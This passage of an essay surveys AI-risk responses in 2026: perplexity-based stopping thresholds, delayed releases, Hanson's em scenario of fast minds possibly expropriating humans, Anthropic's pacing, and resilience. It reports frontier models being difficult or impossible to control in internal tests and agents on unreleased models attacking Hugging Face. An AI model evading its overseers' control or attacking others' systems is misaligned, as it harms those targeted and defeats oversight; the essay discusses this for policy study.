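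A stopping condition, such as a trading halt, requires less of the system because people or a simple program can apply it from outside. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measurement that AI companies could share for a similar purpose. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) recommends perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 16 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely options.

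*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the proposal as a basis for limits on AI development. Companies could agree, for example, to stop and run more tests when a new model's perplexity falls below a certain level. They would have to measure perplexity on the same text and allow for the size of the pieces each model splits it into. A model with a perplexity of 16 on four-character pieces predicts text as well as one with a perplexity of 32 on five-character pieces, since both have one bit of uncertainty per character.

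Pachocki thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, and that other methods mainly put it to use. If so, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, could give early warning of dangerous abilities. But the danger can also depend heavily on how developers put that intelligence to use. Two models with the same perplexity might differ greatly in their ability to attack computers if only one had practised. Researchers could check whether perplexity gives early warning by comparing the perplexity of past models with the dates when they first passed tests of dangerous abilities.

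A company must also act when a model crosses a risk threshold. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because of possible critical cybersecurity risks. Two weeks later, OpenAI said that Astra had reached the critical threshold but that it would soon release the model broadly, initially limiting the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. The threshold led OpenAI to restrict the release but not to stop it.

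### Living beside faster minds

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson describes a world in which slow humans live beside fast minds under shared laws instead of supervising them. The fast minds are whole brain emulations, or "ems", which typically run about 1,000 times as fast as a human. Ems do nearly all the work, and their economy doubles about every month. Humans can't compete for jobs, so they retire and live on their investments, or on charity if they own nothing.

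Hanson expects ems to leave human property alone, at least during the year or two that he thinks their era will last. Ems need property and contracts to deal with each other, and robbing one group of owners would make the others nervous. He compares humans to today's pensioners, whose savings younger workers could take by force, though hardly anyone considers it. Many ems also expect to retire and run more slowly, so they have a personal interest in the rights of slow people.

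Humans in this world can become much richer while losing influence. If an em's investments double every month and a human's double every five weeks, then after a year the human's wealth has grown about 1,350-fold and the em's about 4,100-fold. The human's wealth relative to the em's has fallen by two-thirds.

The ems might also change the laws. One human year is 1,000 years for them, and few legal systems have lasted that long without a revolution. In 1536, English monasteries owned perhaps a quarter of the country's farmland, some of it for more than 500 years. By 1540 the Crown had taken it with Parliament's help. Ems live through four years in about 35 human hours, so a human might lose everything within two days of hearing the first proposal. Other landowners weren't alarmed enough by the monks' losses to defend them, and many bought the land.

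Institutions can also survive for centuries. Some Oxford colleges still own land they acquired in the thirteenth century. Humans could improve their chances by hiring fast lawyers, though they would then have to trust those lawyers. Hanson's ems also start with human memories and attachments, which an AI system might not share. His picture would be more convincing for AI if experiments showed that agents keep agreements with weaker parties even when they could profit by breaking them. Historians could help by counting how many generations property has usually survived when its owners could not defend it.

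### Pausing and pacing

All these remedies need research that takes time, which is the main argument for slowing AI development. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He compared studying the dangers with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are far more informative, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. His most pressing concern is that AI has begun to speed up its own development and could advance faster than people can understand it.

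In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks for a law that would limit how fast AI can improve AI, along with rules on testing and outside evaluators. He calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Anthropic has started to slow down unilaterally. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks, and will wait longer if its safety work is not far enough along by January. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models.

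A fixed wait slows development proportionally more as development gets faster. If a company produces a new frontier model every 90 days, waiting 14 days lengthens the cycle by at most 16 per cent. If AI cut the cycle to a single day, the same wait would make it 15 times as long. The real effect would be smaller because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait. People would still have a minimum time to examine each model, however quickly the previous model designed it.

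Critics have objected to who is setting the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race he wants to slow. Amodei wants governments to impose limits, but those limits could still favor a leading company. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, supports some of Amodei's proposals but thinks his strategy is self-defeating. Anthropic hopes to lead other companies into a "race to the top" on safety, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic also draws them into a race to superintelligence, and that its safety standards are still "woefully inadequate".

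The case for pacing depends on what researchers achieve during the delay, because delay alone doesn't make anything safer. Anthropic could provide useful evidence in January by publishing what it wanted to fix, how much it fixed, and why it decided to start training or to wait.

### Keeping the strongest models inside

Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest models could be safely released. Her sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the debate, said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. There was also debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. The sources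 were anonymous, and their number doesn't indicate how many employees held each view.

Withholding a model makes it harder for criminals to misuse, but it doesn't narrow the gap between the model and the people who run it. The company may even rely on the model more than its customers would. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for programming, agent work and producing data. According to Mills, the agents that attacked Hugging Face also ran on unreleased models.

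Anthropic made the same point in its reply to her: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In August it had said its most capable models didn't require a pause if it followed its safeguards. But by the end of November it had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

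Outsiders are also less likely to find faults in a model they can't use. An internal-only policy would be easier to defend if independent evaluators could examine the model and publish what they found, and if the company put the same limits on its own use as it would on a customer's.

### Whether institutions set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that slowing AI's abilities should be the main defence. They expect those abilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. For instance, AI may find promising drugs sooner, but patients will still have to wait for clinical trials. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed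 society, rather than to a separate species.

They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they see a widening gap between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which fits this pattern because mathematicians can check a proof. It also shows how far AI can get on tasks with checkable answers.

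Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can gain valuable time. They object to relying on any single defence, and to protecting existing institutions for their own sake, because those institutions need reform. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want more resilience, their term for society's ability to withstand harm.

Institutions slow down helpful uses of AI more reliably than harmful ones. A hospital has to wait for a trial before it adopts a new drug, but a criminal who uses AI to attack the hospital's computers doesn't need anybody's permission. Resilience works well against that kind of attack. If the hospital keeps copies of its records offline and its staff can work on paper for a few days, they can recover at human speed from an attack that lasted seconds. Resilience helps much less against an engineered disease, because deaths can't be reversed.
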